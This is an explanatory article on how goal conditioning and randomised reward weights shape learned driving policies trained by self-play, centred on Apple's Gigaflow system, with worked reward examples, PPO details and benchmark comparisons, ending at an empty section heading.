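# Goal conditioning and randomised reward weights in learned driving policies: behavioural diversity, controllability and safety

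## A driving policy that takes its goal and its reward as inputs

A driving policy is a function that turns what a vehicle observes into its next action, such as braking harder or steering left. In most recent research, this function is a neural network. Training gives an ordinary policy a single way of driving. A conditioned policy takes an additional input, called a conditioning vector, whose numbers specify the destination, the weight of each part of the reward, and the vehicle's size. Changing these numbers can make the same network drive to another street, or wait at a red light it would otherwise have run, without retraining.

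Goal conditioning means giving the policy its destination or waypoints as an input. Reward conditioning means drawing the reward's weights at random during training and giving them to the policy as inputs. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) combined the two in Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple. Gigaflow uses reinforcement learning, which searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Its policy learned to drive from 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic, with no human data. Several research groups built on the method in 2026.

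### One car at one junction

A car reaches a red light, and its destination is 18 seconds of driving beyond the junction. The state is everything about the world at that moment, including the position and speed of every road user, the time left on the red light, and each driver's destination. The car receives only part of the state, called its observation. In Gigaflow, the observation covers the car's own motion, points along nearby lanes and road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the position, heading, velocity and size of up to 20 road users within 200 m. It leaves out the other drivers' destinations and their current acceleration.

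Every 0.3 seconds during training, the Gigaflow policy picks one of twelve actions, each combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration. After each step the simulator computes a reward, a number that is positive when, for example, the car reaches its destination and negative when it crashes or crosses the stop line on red. The policy should maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$. Gigaflow uses 0.999 per step, so a reward one minute (200 steps) away counts for 82% of its full value.

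Suppose the car at the light receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a penalty $w$ for crossing on red, and nothing else matters. If it runs the light, it arrives after 60 steps and its discounted return is $0.999^{60} - w$, or about $0.942 - w$. If it waits nine seconds, it arrives after 90 steps and its return is $0.999^{90}$, about 0.914. Waiting is better when $w$ is larger than roughly 0.028. Below that figure, the delay reduces the return by more than the penalty would, so the best policy for this reward runs the light.

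Real junctions are less certain, because cross traffic may come and the car cannot observe how long the red will last. So the return becomes an expectation, and the value function gives that expectation for each state $s$ under a policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Gigaflow trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward a car can expect. The critic's estimates fall when a car takes a sharp corner too fast or stands still in front of another approaching at 36 km/h.

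Gigaflow's search algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it as a loop. Many copies of the current policy drive for a fixed number of steps. For each action the algorithm then estimates an advantage $\hat{A}$, meaning how much better things went than the critic had predicted, and it adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. Several rounds of adjustment on the same data can wreck a policy, so PPO limits them. It takes the ratio $\rho$ between the new and the old probability of an action and maximises the average of

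$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value Gigaflow also uses, the training objective gives no further gain for making a good action more likely once its probability has risen by 20% in that round. The loop then collects fresh data. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. They measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit. Most driving is uneventful and the network learns almost nothing from it, so Gigaflow discards the roughly 80% of training steps whose advantage is close to zero. This more than doubles the speed of training.

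### Self-play with one shared network

A policy trained on an empty road learns nothing about traffic, so training needs other vehicles, which can follow hand-written rules or recordings. In self-play, copies of the policy control all or most of the vehicles in the scene. Gigaflow puts up to 150 vehicles in one simulated world and controls them all with the same network. The network computes all their actions in one pass, each from that vehicle's own observation and conditioning vector. Each vehicle maximises its own reward, and experience from nearly all of them goes into the same update of the network.

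*TerraZero* (2026), a later self-play paper, describes the appeal of self-play as an automatic curriculum. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and harder interactions appear without anyone designing them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked the effect in a test scene where an obstruction narrows several highway lanes to one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward without colliding, but only those on the right got through. Merging appeared at around five billion steps, though cars from the leftmost lane still usually failed. By 100 billion, every car succeeded reliably.

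Self-play does not guarantee a better driver. The main worry for use on real roads, raised in *SPACeR* (2025), is that policies trained with copies of themselves can drift away from human habits and then fail to coordinate with people. *DriveZero* (2026) compares training with and without self-play. The self-play version used the same policy for the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose driving is under test) and up to ten others, while the baseline trained a single car among recorded and rule-driven traffic. Average scores were about equal, even though the self-play version had twice as many updates. That experiment still mixed recorded and rule-driven cars into its self-play traffic and ran far below Gigaflow's scale, so it is stronger evidence against the claim that self-play always helps than against Gigaflow's version of it.

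Plain copies have a further weakness: they all want the same things. Gigaflow's answer is to let the copies differ in what they want.

### The notation, and why goals are a kind of reward

A conditioned policy has the form

$$\pi(a \mid o, g, w)$$

It gives the probability of action $a$ for an observation $o$, a goal $g$ and a list of reward weights $w$. The size and handling of the vehicle belong to the conditioning vector too; the notation counts them as part of $o$ to stay short. The reward is a weighted sum of terms:

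$$r(s, a; g, w) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(s, a; g)$$

One term $r_k$ might register a collision, another a reached waypoint, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much that term counts. One particular choice of weights for a trained policy is a setting, and the behaviour it produces is a driving style. During training, the simulator draws a fresh $g$ and $w$ for every vehicle at the start of each episode, and the algorithm looks for the one network that earns the highest return on average over all the draws:

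$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{g,\,w}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t; g, w)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The policy can learn different driving styles only because it receives the same $w$ that is used to score it. If the weights varied but stayed hidden, the expected reward would depend only on the average of each weight, and the network would learn one style to suit that average. At the red light, with hidden penalties spread evenly between 0 and 1, every driver would wait, because the average penalty of 0.5 is far above 0.028. When the policy receives the weights, drivers with a penalty near zero can learn to go.

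Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best, so only the ratios matter. Gigaflow fixes the scale by always giving a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. For any fixed behaviour, the return changes linearly with each weight, but the best behaviour can switch abruptly where the lines for two behaviours cross, as it does at 0.028 in the example. This makes smooth control harder. A trained network only approximates the best behaviour, and may blur the switch or put it in the wrong place.

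Gigaflow's actual reward differs slightly from the formula. Some of the numbers it randomises are parameters within a reward term rather than weights that multiply it, including the distance at which a goal counts as reached and the preferred offset from the lane centre. Like the weights, these parameters change what the policy is rewarded for, and the policy receives them as inputs.

Goal conditioning is a special case of conditioning on reward weights. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) notes that every goal $g$ corresponds to a reward function $r_g$. In driving, each numbered destination on a map can have its own reward term, which equals 1 when the car arrives there. A weight list with a 1 in position 37 and zeros for all the other destinations is then equivalent to the instruction "drive to destination 37".

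The goal $g$ and the weights $w$ are still worth distinguishing, because the goal mostly changes where the car goes and the weights mostly change how it drives. In use, a passenger would pick a destination for each trip, while a developer would normally choose the weights in advance and leave them alone. A car that follows its goal badly takes a wrong turn, whereas one that responds badly to its stop-line weight may enter a junction on red. The weights can also change the route, though. In Gigaflow, a driver with a low penalty for reversing may make a multi-point turn to reach a goal behind it, where another driver would go around the block.

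The goal or reward weights given to the policy can also differ from those used to score it. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the value function so that the policy can follow one goal while the reward is defined by another. Reward weights can be separated in the same way. For example, running a policy with an aggressive setting and scoring it with a safety-focused reward measures how much that setting reduces safety.

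### Four sources of varied behaviour

Two cars that share one network can behave differently for four reasons, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Source | What Gigaflow varies | How long one draw lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random action choice | The network outputs probabilities for the twelve actions, and the simulator samples one | One step |
| Vehicle size and dynamics | Length from 0.8 to 7 m, width from 0.8 to 3 m, response to throttle and steering, limits on speed and acceleration | One episode |
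| Goal | A final destination and up to three waypoints before it | One episode, with the waypoints in sequence |
| Reward weights | The penalties for collisions, discomfort, red lights and so on | One episode |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues illustrate three of these inputs in one figure. In the first panel, the policy gets three different goals, and its trajectories diverge accordingly. The next panel adds randomised reward parameters, and the trajectories spread further. In another, only the vehicle's dimensions change. A narrow vehicle gets past an obstacle, a compact one with a tight turning circle makes a U-turn, and a big one has to make a three-point turn. Because these are single scenes, they show that each input can change a trajectory, but not that it does so reliably.

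The third of those panels has little to do with style. A long vehicle makes a three-point turn because it cannot turn any other way, and it would do so on a cautious or an aggressive setting. Random action choice can also mislead, since repeated runs with the same start, goal and weights still differ. Attributing a change in driving to the weights requires holding the other three sources of variation constant or averaging over many runs.

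Gigaflow also uses its size range to represent different kinds of road user. A pedestrian has the footprint of a person but moves by the same equations as a truck. *SHRED* (2026), which describes a self-play system for mixed road users, criticises Gigaflow for giving all its agents the same model of motion and the same way of generating goals, and for getting its variety mainly from the conditioning variables. *SHRED* instead gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics, rewards and goals.

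### Where conditioned policies came from

The idea predates its use in driving. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites work on it from 1993 and describes Horde, a 2011 system that learned a separate value function for each goal. Learning a separate function for every destination in a city would not scale. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the separate functions with a single one, $V(s, g; \theta)$, that takes the goal as an input. Nearby goals have similar values, so a network can estimate values for goals it was not trained on. A network trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze could also be used to reach goals in the fourth. The paper's definition of a goal is broad enough to include a vector that describes an arbitrary reward function.

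The closest precedent for Gigaflow's reward weights is *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, in which Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016) trained a network to play the shooter Doom. For each possible action, the network predicted how three measurements (ammunition, health and kills) would change over the next 32 steps. It then took the action with the highest weighted sum of predicted changes. They called the vector of weights the "goal", but it corresponds to $w$ here, not $g$. They trained one version with fixed weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. For two others, they drew each weight at random in every episode, between 0 and 1 for one version and between −1 and 1 for the other.

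On the fixed weights, the specialist averaged 33.6 kills per episode and the version trained on weights from 0 to 1 averaged 31.5, so the flexible version performed only slightly worse. When the weights counted only health, the specialist ended its episodes with an average health of 2.7, against 77.8 for the flexible version. The most useful result for driving comes from a test in which the goal was to save health and ammunition and to avoid kills, which needs a weight of −1. The version trained on weights from 0 to 1 finished with an average health of 4.4, while the version trained with negative weights reached 83.6. The interval from which training draws a weight is its training range, and in this case a network that coped well with new weights inside the range did badly on one outside it. Koltun is also an author of the Gigaflow paper, which cites the Doom work for the idea that a user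 can change such parameters after training.

A third line of work uses similar terms but conditions the policy on a target return. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) trains a policy $\pi(a \mid s, Z)$, where $Z$ is the target return. The method labels each past trajectory with the return it earned and trains the network to reproduce the trajectory's actions given that label. At test time, the user sets a high target return. *RvS* (2021) puts these policies in one framework with goal-conditioned ones and mentions the parameters of a reward function as another possible input. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) uses the same basic definition. Conditioning on a target return differs greatly in practice from conditioning on reward weights, because the target sets how much reward to collect but not which behaviour should earn it. A policy given a low target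 could meet it by crashing or by driving too slowly, and only reward weights distinguish between the two.

### Gigaflow's scale and the tools around it

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mainly added scale to these ideas. Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. A full training run takes under ten days and covers a trillion simulated steps, or about 9,500 years of driving. They estimate a cost of under five US dollars per million kilometres, so the run's 1.6 billion km would cost less than 8,000 dollars. The roads come from eight synthetic maps with a total of 136 km of drivable lanes, which the system stretches, shears and mirrors into 128 variants.

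The policy and the critic are small networks with about three million parameters each, and only the policy is needed to drive. Small encoder networks process the car's own state, its goal and its reward weights. Others process the sets of nearby vehicles and map points, and their output does not depend on the order of the items. The encoders feed into three layers of 1,024 units, which output the action probabilities. The policy has no separate planning module. In long simulated runs with settings that put safety first, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

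Later systems use the same method at a smaller scale. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) re-implements it with 2.7 million parameters and 25 billion training steps, a fortieth of the original number, and uses the result as a teacher for policies that drive from camera images. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trains conditioned policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team aims to put a self-play policy on the road. These policies performed worse than Gigaflow on the two standard benchmarks the team tried.

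Such results depend on the traffic model, meaning whatever drives the other vehicles in the test. A few simulators, datasets and traffic models come up again and again:

- CARLA is an open simulator of city driving, whose benchmark routes mix rule-driven traffic with staged incidents such as a pedestrian who darts into the road.
- nuPlan is a benchmark of short scenes from real driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with a score from 0 to 100 that combines at-fault collisions, progress, comfort and other measures.
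- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a large collection of recorded road-user movements from several US cities, in scenes about nine seconds long.
- Waymax is the simulator that turns those recordings into interactive tests, in which a policy can take over a vehicle.
- PufferDrive, which Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues described in *PufferDrive 2.0* (2025), is an open-source training simulator that runs up to 300,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor.
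- The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula for following the car ahead, $\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^{*}/s)^2\right)$, in which a car with acceleration limit $a$ eases off as its speed $v$ nears the desired speed $v_0$ or as the gap $s$ shrinks towards the safety margin $s^{*}$ (the exponent $\delta$ is usually 4).
- Log replay moves the other road users along their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so a replayed car will drive straight into an ego vehicle that has stopped where the original driver did not.

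## How goals change the route

A goal specifies where the vehicle must go, and the policy must find a way there. Systems differ in where their goals come from and how much of the route they provide with each goal.

### How Gigaflow sets a goal

At the start of an episode, Gigaflow places each vehicle on the road at a random position and heading. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues build the vehicle's waypoints and final goal as a chain whose first point can lie anywhere on the map. Each later point lies 20 to 200 m from the one before, in a lane whose heading differs by at most 60 degrees, so that the sequence resembles an ordinary drive. If no such point exists, as in a dead end, the simulator gradually relaxes these limits.

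The heading rule applies between points, but not between the vehicle and its first point. A car can therefore start facing away from its goal, so training regularly includes turning round.

Reaching a point earns a reward of 1 under this condition:

$$\lVert x - g \rVert < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \left(g \text{ is a waypoint, or } |v| < 3 \text{ m/s}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the vehicle's position, $v$ is its speed, and $\delta$ is the goal radius, which the simulator draws between 2 and 12 m for each vehicle. A vehicle may pass a waypoint at any speed, but its final goal counts as reached only once it has slowed to about 11 km/h.

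The policy also needs information about which roads lead to the goal. It observes nearby lanes as points 40 m apart, each with its driving distance to the next goal. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths through a network, computes these distances for the whole map before training starts. At a junction, the policy can compare the lane points on each exit to find which is closest to the goal by road.

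### What the policy has to work out

The precomputed distances don't account for traffic. They stay the same when a lorry breaks down or a queue forms, so the policy has to learn when to move into a turning lane, which gap to take, and when to take a longer route.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked a road to test whether their policy would change its route. The policy drove to its goal in about 20 seconds when the road was clear. It took a different route when there was an obstruction 156 m ahead, even though the precomputed distances still favoured the blocked one. The policy has no planning module, so it must have learned from experience that driving towards such an obstruction delays the goal reward. In another scene, it turned round either by circling the block or by making a three-point turn, depending on the traffic.

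These single scenes do not show how often the policy makes a detour. The obstruction was also within 200 m, the range in which the policy observes other vehicles. Gigaflow's policy has no memory, so once a blocked road is out of view, it has only the distances to guide it and could return to that road.

Closer waypoints leave less for the policy to work out. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* receive up to eight waypoints, about five seconds of driving apart, instead of road distances. They observe the next two waypoints. They still often left CARLA's test routes, in some cases when stopped vehicles blocked the way to a waypoint.

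### One junction, three goals and two radii

Suppose a car is in the right-hand of two lanes, 100 m before a crossroads, and only the left-hand lane allows a left turn. It could have any of three goals:

- **Straight on, 200 m past the junction.** The lane point just beyond the junction shows about 200 m to the goal, and the points on the side roads show much more. The car can stay in its lane.
- **150 m down the road to the left.** The point round the left-hand corner now shows about 150 m. The point straight ahead might show 700 m, because a car there would have to go round the block. The car has to change lanes within 100 m, or about seven seconds at 50 km/h.
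- **Behind the car, on the other side of the road.** The car has to reverse its direction of travel. It can make a U-turn, make a three-point turn or go round the block.

The goal requires the left turn in the second case and the change of direction in the third, but it doesn't determine how early the car changes lanes, how small a gap it accepts, whether it brakes for an amber light, or which way it turns round.

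The same car might instead have a single waypoint 60 m ahead, in the centre of the left-hand lane, on a road where lanes are 3.5 m wide. With a 2 m radius, a car that stays in the centre of the right-hand lane passes 3.5 m from the waypoint and gets no reward, so it has to move at least 1.5 m to the left. With a 12 m radius, it gets the reward without steering, about 11.5 m before it draws level with the waypoint. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw the same effect in nuPlan scenes, where a small enough radius made the policy change lanes to get closer to its goal.

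A large radius can let a car skip a turn. If a waypoint lies 10 m into a side street, a car that drives straight across the junction may come within 12 m of it and still collect the reward. With a small radius, the car may miss a waypoint and could then have to turn back. *Argus* (2026), which continues self-play training on reconstructions of recorded scenes, avoids this by skipping any waypoint that the car passes without reaching.

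The radius therefore affects both the route and the driving style. *CounterPlay* (2026), a method for improving self-play policies after their main training, samples the radius together with each vehicle's preferences for safety, comfort, lane position and target speed. *Pictura* (2026), a self-play system with simulated camera views, keeps Gigaflow's range of 2 to 12 m for vehicles but caps the radius at 0.5 m for pedestrians. It also samples the goal speed from 0 to 20 m/s, whereas Gigaflow fixes it at 3 m/s.

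### Recorded end points as goals

The place where a driver ended up in a recorded trip can serve as a goal. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues took goals from Waymo recordings this way in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025). Each vehicle started where its recording started, and its goal was its recorded position nine seconds later. It earned a reward of 1 for coming within 2 m of that position and lost 0.5 for a collision or for leaving the road. These reward weights were the same for every vehicle. The scenes had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. A network of about 50,000 parameters learned the task in a day on one graphics processor.

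In 10,000 unseen scenes, an average of 99.81% of the vehicles reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% went off the road. These figures overstate the policy's performance, because many vehicles start right next to their goals and only have to stay put. When Cornelisse and colleagues excluded those vehicles, 99.20% of the rest reached their goals, 1.8% collided and 0.6% went off the road. About 9% of the scenes contained at least one failure.

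The paper contrasts this with leading models that imitate recorded drivers. Those models collide in 5 to 6% of scenarios, but the comparison is uneven because they have to predict where each driver will go, whereas the self-play policy receives that information as an input.

A recorded end point gives the policy more than a destination. If the recorded driver stopped at a red light, the end point lies at the stop line, and a policy that drives there will stop in the right place without responding to the light. An end point 120 m ahead after nine seconds implies that the road was clear enough to average 13 m/s, and the end point also identifies the lane. A passenger can give a car an address, but nobody can tell it where it will be in nine seconds, because that depends on traffic. A high completion rate on recorded goals is therefore good evidence that a policy can steer to a point without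 crashing, but weaker evidence that it can judge when to wait.

*DriveZero* also trains on recorded future positions, but when it follows a route, its goals are one near and one far point along that route. Their distances depend on the car's speed, and the system moves them at every step. These points contain no information about what the traffic is about to do. Because a recording contains only one of several valid futures, the system also has its goal-conditioned policy drive the same scene towards other goals, which produces extra training examples for a camera-based policy.

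Recordings also determine which manoeuvres the policy gets to practise. In the Waymo data, only 0.73% of the vehicles made a U-turn and 1.13% reversed, mostly to pull out of a parking space. When Cornelisse and colleagues took 13 scenes in which every vehicle had reached its goal and moved the goals behind the vehicles, the completion rate fell from 100% to 53.5%. The policy may have learned to drive forwards as much as to reach its goal, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation. Fifteen minutes of further training on those 13 scenes brought completion back to 100%. The policy can therefore learn the manoeuvre quickly, but the test used the same scenes, so it does not show whether the skill carries over to others.

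Choosing goals at random does not help if the sampling rule leaves the same gap. *TerraZero* can draw goals by following the lanes forwards and picking a random branch at each junction, but it rejects any goal that falls behind the vehicle. Gigaflow does not restrict its first point in this way.

### Commands as goals

A camera-based policy often gets a command such as "left" instead of a goal point. The approach goes back to conditional imitation learning, which Codevilla and colleagues introduced in 2018. They trained a network to copy human driving from camera images and added the driver's intention as an input, because an image of a junction does not show which way the driver will turn.

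*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses four commands: left, straight, right and unknown. The simulator chooses the command using the point 20 m ahead on the vehicle's recorded path. If that point is more than 2 m to one side, the command is left or right, and otherwise it is straight. Benchmarks for camera-based driving use commands of this kind. The teacher policy also receives them, so that it does not have much more information than the camera-based policy that learns from it.

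A command carries much less information than a point. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 m in about 1.4 seconds, which is too little time to change lanes before a turn. The rule also treats some bends as turns. On any curve with a radius under about 100 m, the path 20 m ahead lies more than 2 m to the side, so a car that is only following the road gets a turn command.

The reward in that system still depends on the recorded end point, which the policy does not observe. Two cars with the same view and the same command can earn their goal reward in different places, so the policy can only learn what works best on average, as it would with hidden reward weights. The recording also affects training through each vehicle's speed limit, which the simulator bases on the recorded driver's top speed.

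| System | What the policy receives | What earns the goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues) | Map points, with road distances to the next one | Coming within 2–12 m of each point, and slowing down at the last |
| *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* | The next two waypoints | Coming within 1–3 m of each |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | The recorded end point | Coming within 2 m of it |
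| *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* | Left, straight, right or unknown | Coming within 2–12 m of the recorded end point |

### When the destination is unknown

In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a policy must simulate recorded road users whose destinations are unknown. It receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The score, from 0 to 1, depends on how likely the recorded behaviour is under the policy's simulations, measured by speed, acceleration, distance to other objects, collisions and similar quantities.

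A goal-conditioned policy cannot start without a goal, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had to guess one for each vehicle. They drew candidate positions from the map and discarded those that the vehicle could not reach or could reach trivially. They kept the others with a probability proportional to the critic's value estimate:

$$P(g) \propto V(s, g)$$

This favours goals that the policy is predicted to reach soon and safely, though the preference for near goals is mild. If reaching the goal were the only reward, a goal five seconds away would have a value of about 0.98 and one a minute away about 0.82, so the nearer goal would be chosen 55% of the time. The estimate also reflects how well each goal suits Gigaflow's policy, and human drivers may choose where to go for other reasons.

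Gigaflow scored 0.62 without any training on human driving. The best model listed for comparison scored 0.66, and the recorded humans scored 0.72. A policy that kept every road user stationary scored 0.50, so the useful range is quite narrow. The stationary policy also did as well as Gigaflow on collisions, so Gigaflow's good collision results are little evidence of realism. On speed, Gigaflow scored 0.26, while the five models that beat it overall scored between 0.43 and 0.48. That gap could come from pursuing the wrong goal or from driving to the right goal in an unhuman way, and the score does not distinguish between them. Some of the total was unrelated to driving, since adding a little random noise to the positions to imitate sensor error raised the score by two points.

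Later traffic models report higher scores than Gigaflow. *CaFe* (2026), which generates traffic from text instructions, reports 0.763, but this figure is probably not on the same scale as Gigaflow's. Gigaflow's result uses the 2023 scoring rules, under which even the recorded humans scored below 0.763.

Models that imitate recordings do not need a goal because they sample at random from likely behaviours, but this means a developer cannot request a particular one. *RLFTSim* (2026) fine-tunes such a model to follow goals supplied from outside. Each goal then has to stay private to its vehicle, as in Gigaflow. *CaFe* reports that instructions broadcast to the whole scene affected 82.7% of the nearby vehicles that had no instruction of their own, compared with none when instructions and plans were private.

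### Why varied goals do not produce varied styles

Even with a precise goal, a policy can vary a lot in how it drives. In Waymax, Gigaflow's policy received each recorded end point as a waypoint, with two more goals 50 and 100 m beyond it. Its position still differed from the recorded driver's position at the same moment by 5.87 m on average, compared with 2.26 m for a policy trained to imitate the recordings.

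Sampling more goals varies the vehicles' routes but not their driving styles. Cornelisse and colleagues trained vehicles with thousands of different goals but identical reward weights, so a car that turns left and one that goes straight on make the same trade-off between arriving early and risking a collision.

Goals can shift driving style slightly as a side effect. At the red light in the earlier example, a car 18 seconds from its goal gains about 0.028 in discounted reward by skipping the nine-second wait. If the goal is five minutes away, the car gains only about 0.011, because discounting has already shrunk the reward. With a red-light penalty of 0.02, the best policy runs the light when the goal is near and waits when it is far. Developers could hardly use this effect to make a driver cautious, because they would have to choose distant destinations.

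## How randomised reward weights produce different driving styles

Two Gigaflow cars with the same goal, body and network can still drive differently, because the simulator scores them differently. If both scrape a parked car at walking pace, one might lose 0.2 points of reward and the other 3.

### Gigaflow's reward, term by term

A vehicle's reward at each step is the sum of ten terms, which contain thirteen adjustable numbers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues draw ten of these uniformly at random for each vehicle and fix the other three: the velocity bonus, the time-step penalty and the maximum speed at which a final goal counts as reached. In each row of the table, $w$ is the weight of that row's term.

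| Term | Effect on the reward | Training range | What the range should vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching a waypoint or the final goal | Goal radius 2–12 m | How closely the driver keeps to its route |
| Collision | $-(w + 0.1 \times \text{speed in m/s})$ | 0–3 | Tolerance of risk |
| Off-road | $-w$ for leaving the road | 0–3 | Care near the road edge |
| Comfort | $-w$ per step for each limit exceeded | 0–0.1 | Smoothness |
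| Lane alignment | A tiny bonus for driving parallel to the lane, and a penalty for driving against it | 0.00025–0.025 per second, plus a speed factor of 0–1 | Willingness to drive against traffic |
| Lane centring | About $-w$ per second for each metre from the preferred line | 0.00025–0.0075, with the line up to 0.5 m either side of the centre | Position in the lane and reluctance to leave it |
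| Velocity | +0.0025 per second when moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Fixed | Nothing |
| Reversing | $-w$ per second | 0.00025–0.0075 | Three-point turns or a drive round the block |
| Stop line | $-w$ for crossing on red | 0–1 | Obedience to red lights |
| Time step | −0.000025 per second, except when stationary | Fixed | Nothing |

Because the collision penalty grows with the car's own speed, its weight matters most in slow traffic. At 1 m/s, the penalty ranges from 0.1 to 3.1 depending on the weight, a 31-fold difference. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it ranges from 2 to 5, so even the most aggressive driver has a strong reason to avoid a fast crash. The penalty does not depend on fault, so a stationary car still loses $w$ when another driver hits it.

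The comfort term sets limits of 3 m/s² on forward acceleration and braking, 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration, and 5 m/s³ on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Among Gigaflow's twelve actions, only those with the hardest braking command exceed the jerk limit. A driver that avoids them takes more than a second to reach full braking, so a high comfort weight favours braking early. With the comfort weight at the top of its range, a four-second emergency stop from 72 km/h incurs a penalty of about 1.3, which is larger than the reward for reaching a goal but smaller than the penalty for a crash at that speed.

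The lane-alignment weights vary most in their effect. For a car that drives against traffic for ten seconds at 10 m/s, the penalty ranges from 0.0025 to 2.75, about a thousandfold. If the weights are drawn uniformly, the penalty is less than 0.05 for roughly 4% of drivers. This fits Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' description of a training world in which a rare few drivers are willing to drive the wrong way.

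The velocity bonus is small, but it affects the choice of route. Suppose a goal lies just behind the car, and driving round the block takes 30 seconds longer than a three-point turn with five seconds in reverse. The longer route delays the goal reward by 100 steps, which reduces its value by about 0.095. The extra driving earns about 0.071 in velocity bonus, so the detour lowers the total reward by only 0.024. Five seconds in reverse brings a penalty of $5w$, where $w$ is the reversing weight, and this passes 0.024 when $w$ is about 0.005. If nothing else differed, drivers with a lower weight should turn in the road, and the others should go round the block.

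A car that drove around forever would collect at most 0.75 in discounted velocity bonus, so it always does better to arrive early and collect the goal reward of 1. The bonus is the same at 10 km/h as at 50 km/h, and there is no penalty for speeding. Fast and slow drivers differ mainly in their vehicle properties, which cap each car's speed at between 13 and 30 m/s.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added the velocity bonus because it speeds up early training and helps the policy avoid gridlock. The time-step penalty matters much less. Discounting a goal reward of 1 reduces a moving car's return by over 100 times as much per second as the penalty does.

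### Drawing the weights and learning from them

Training repeats the following steps:

1. At the start of an episode, which lasts up to 1,200 steps (six minutes), the simulator draws the ten random numbers for each vehicle, independently of the other vehicles.
2. At each step, the policy chooses an action from the vehicle's observation, goal and weights.
3. The simulator works out the ten terms and adds them up using that vehicle's own weights.
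4. The critic, which also receives the weights, predicts the vehicle's future reward.
5. After 128 steps, PPO pools the experience of vehicles with all kinds of weights and updates the policy and the critic. It goes through the pooled data three times, in batches of 256,000 steps.

For a single vehicle among others with different weights, the training objective given earlier takes this form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{w' \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_k w_k\, r_k(s_t, a_t; g)\right]$$

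Here $p$ is the distribution over the training ranges, $w$ is the car's own list of weights, and $w'$ is the other cars' weights. Because only its own reward counts, a car gains nothing from letting another car merge unless doing so helps it avoid a crash or a jam.

The critic needs the weights because the same situation has a different value for different drivers. A car that is certain to run a red light in the next second is about to lose 0.9 if its stop-line weight is 0.9, but only 0.1 if the weight is 0.1. A critic without access to the weights would predict a loss of around 0.5 in both cases. The same actions would then look worse than expected in the first case and better than expected in the second, which would add noise to every advantage estimate.

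Ten random numbers produce far too many combinations to train separately. Even three levels for each number would give 59,049 driving styles. An exact combination almost never comes up twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. It gets little training in some regions of the space. Only one draw in a thousand puts the collision, off-road and stop-line weights all in the top tenth of their ranges, where Gigaflow's safety-first settings lie. At Gigaflow's scale that is still about a billion training steps, but a run with a billion steps in total would have only a million there.

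### Why drivers see their own weights and nobody else's

A policy that does not receive its reward weights as input learns a single driving style suited to their averages. In Gigaflow, every car would drive as if its collision weight were 1.5, its stop-line weight 0.5 and its comfort weight 0.05. The policy could not infer its weights from experience either, because it does not observe its reward and has no memory.

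The goal radius is part of a reward term, so hiding it from the policy would have a different effect. At a distance of $d$ metres from the goal, for $d$ between 2 and 12, the chance that the radius is at least $d$ is $(12 - d)/10$. Getting closer would therefore raise the chance of reward until the car was within 2 m, where the reward is certain. All cars would behave like those with the smallest radius, except where the last few metres were difficult.

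The policy cannot see other drivers' reward weights because cars on real roads do not transmit their preferences. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also want the policy to cope with drivers it cannot predict. A car with a green light may see another approaching from the side. The other driver may have a stop-line weight of 0.9 and be about to brake, or a weight of 0.01 and no intention of stopping. If the policy could see the weight, it would need to slow down only for the second driver. Because it cannot, it has to judge from the other car's position and speed, and prepare for both possibilities.

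### A red light, worked through

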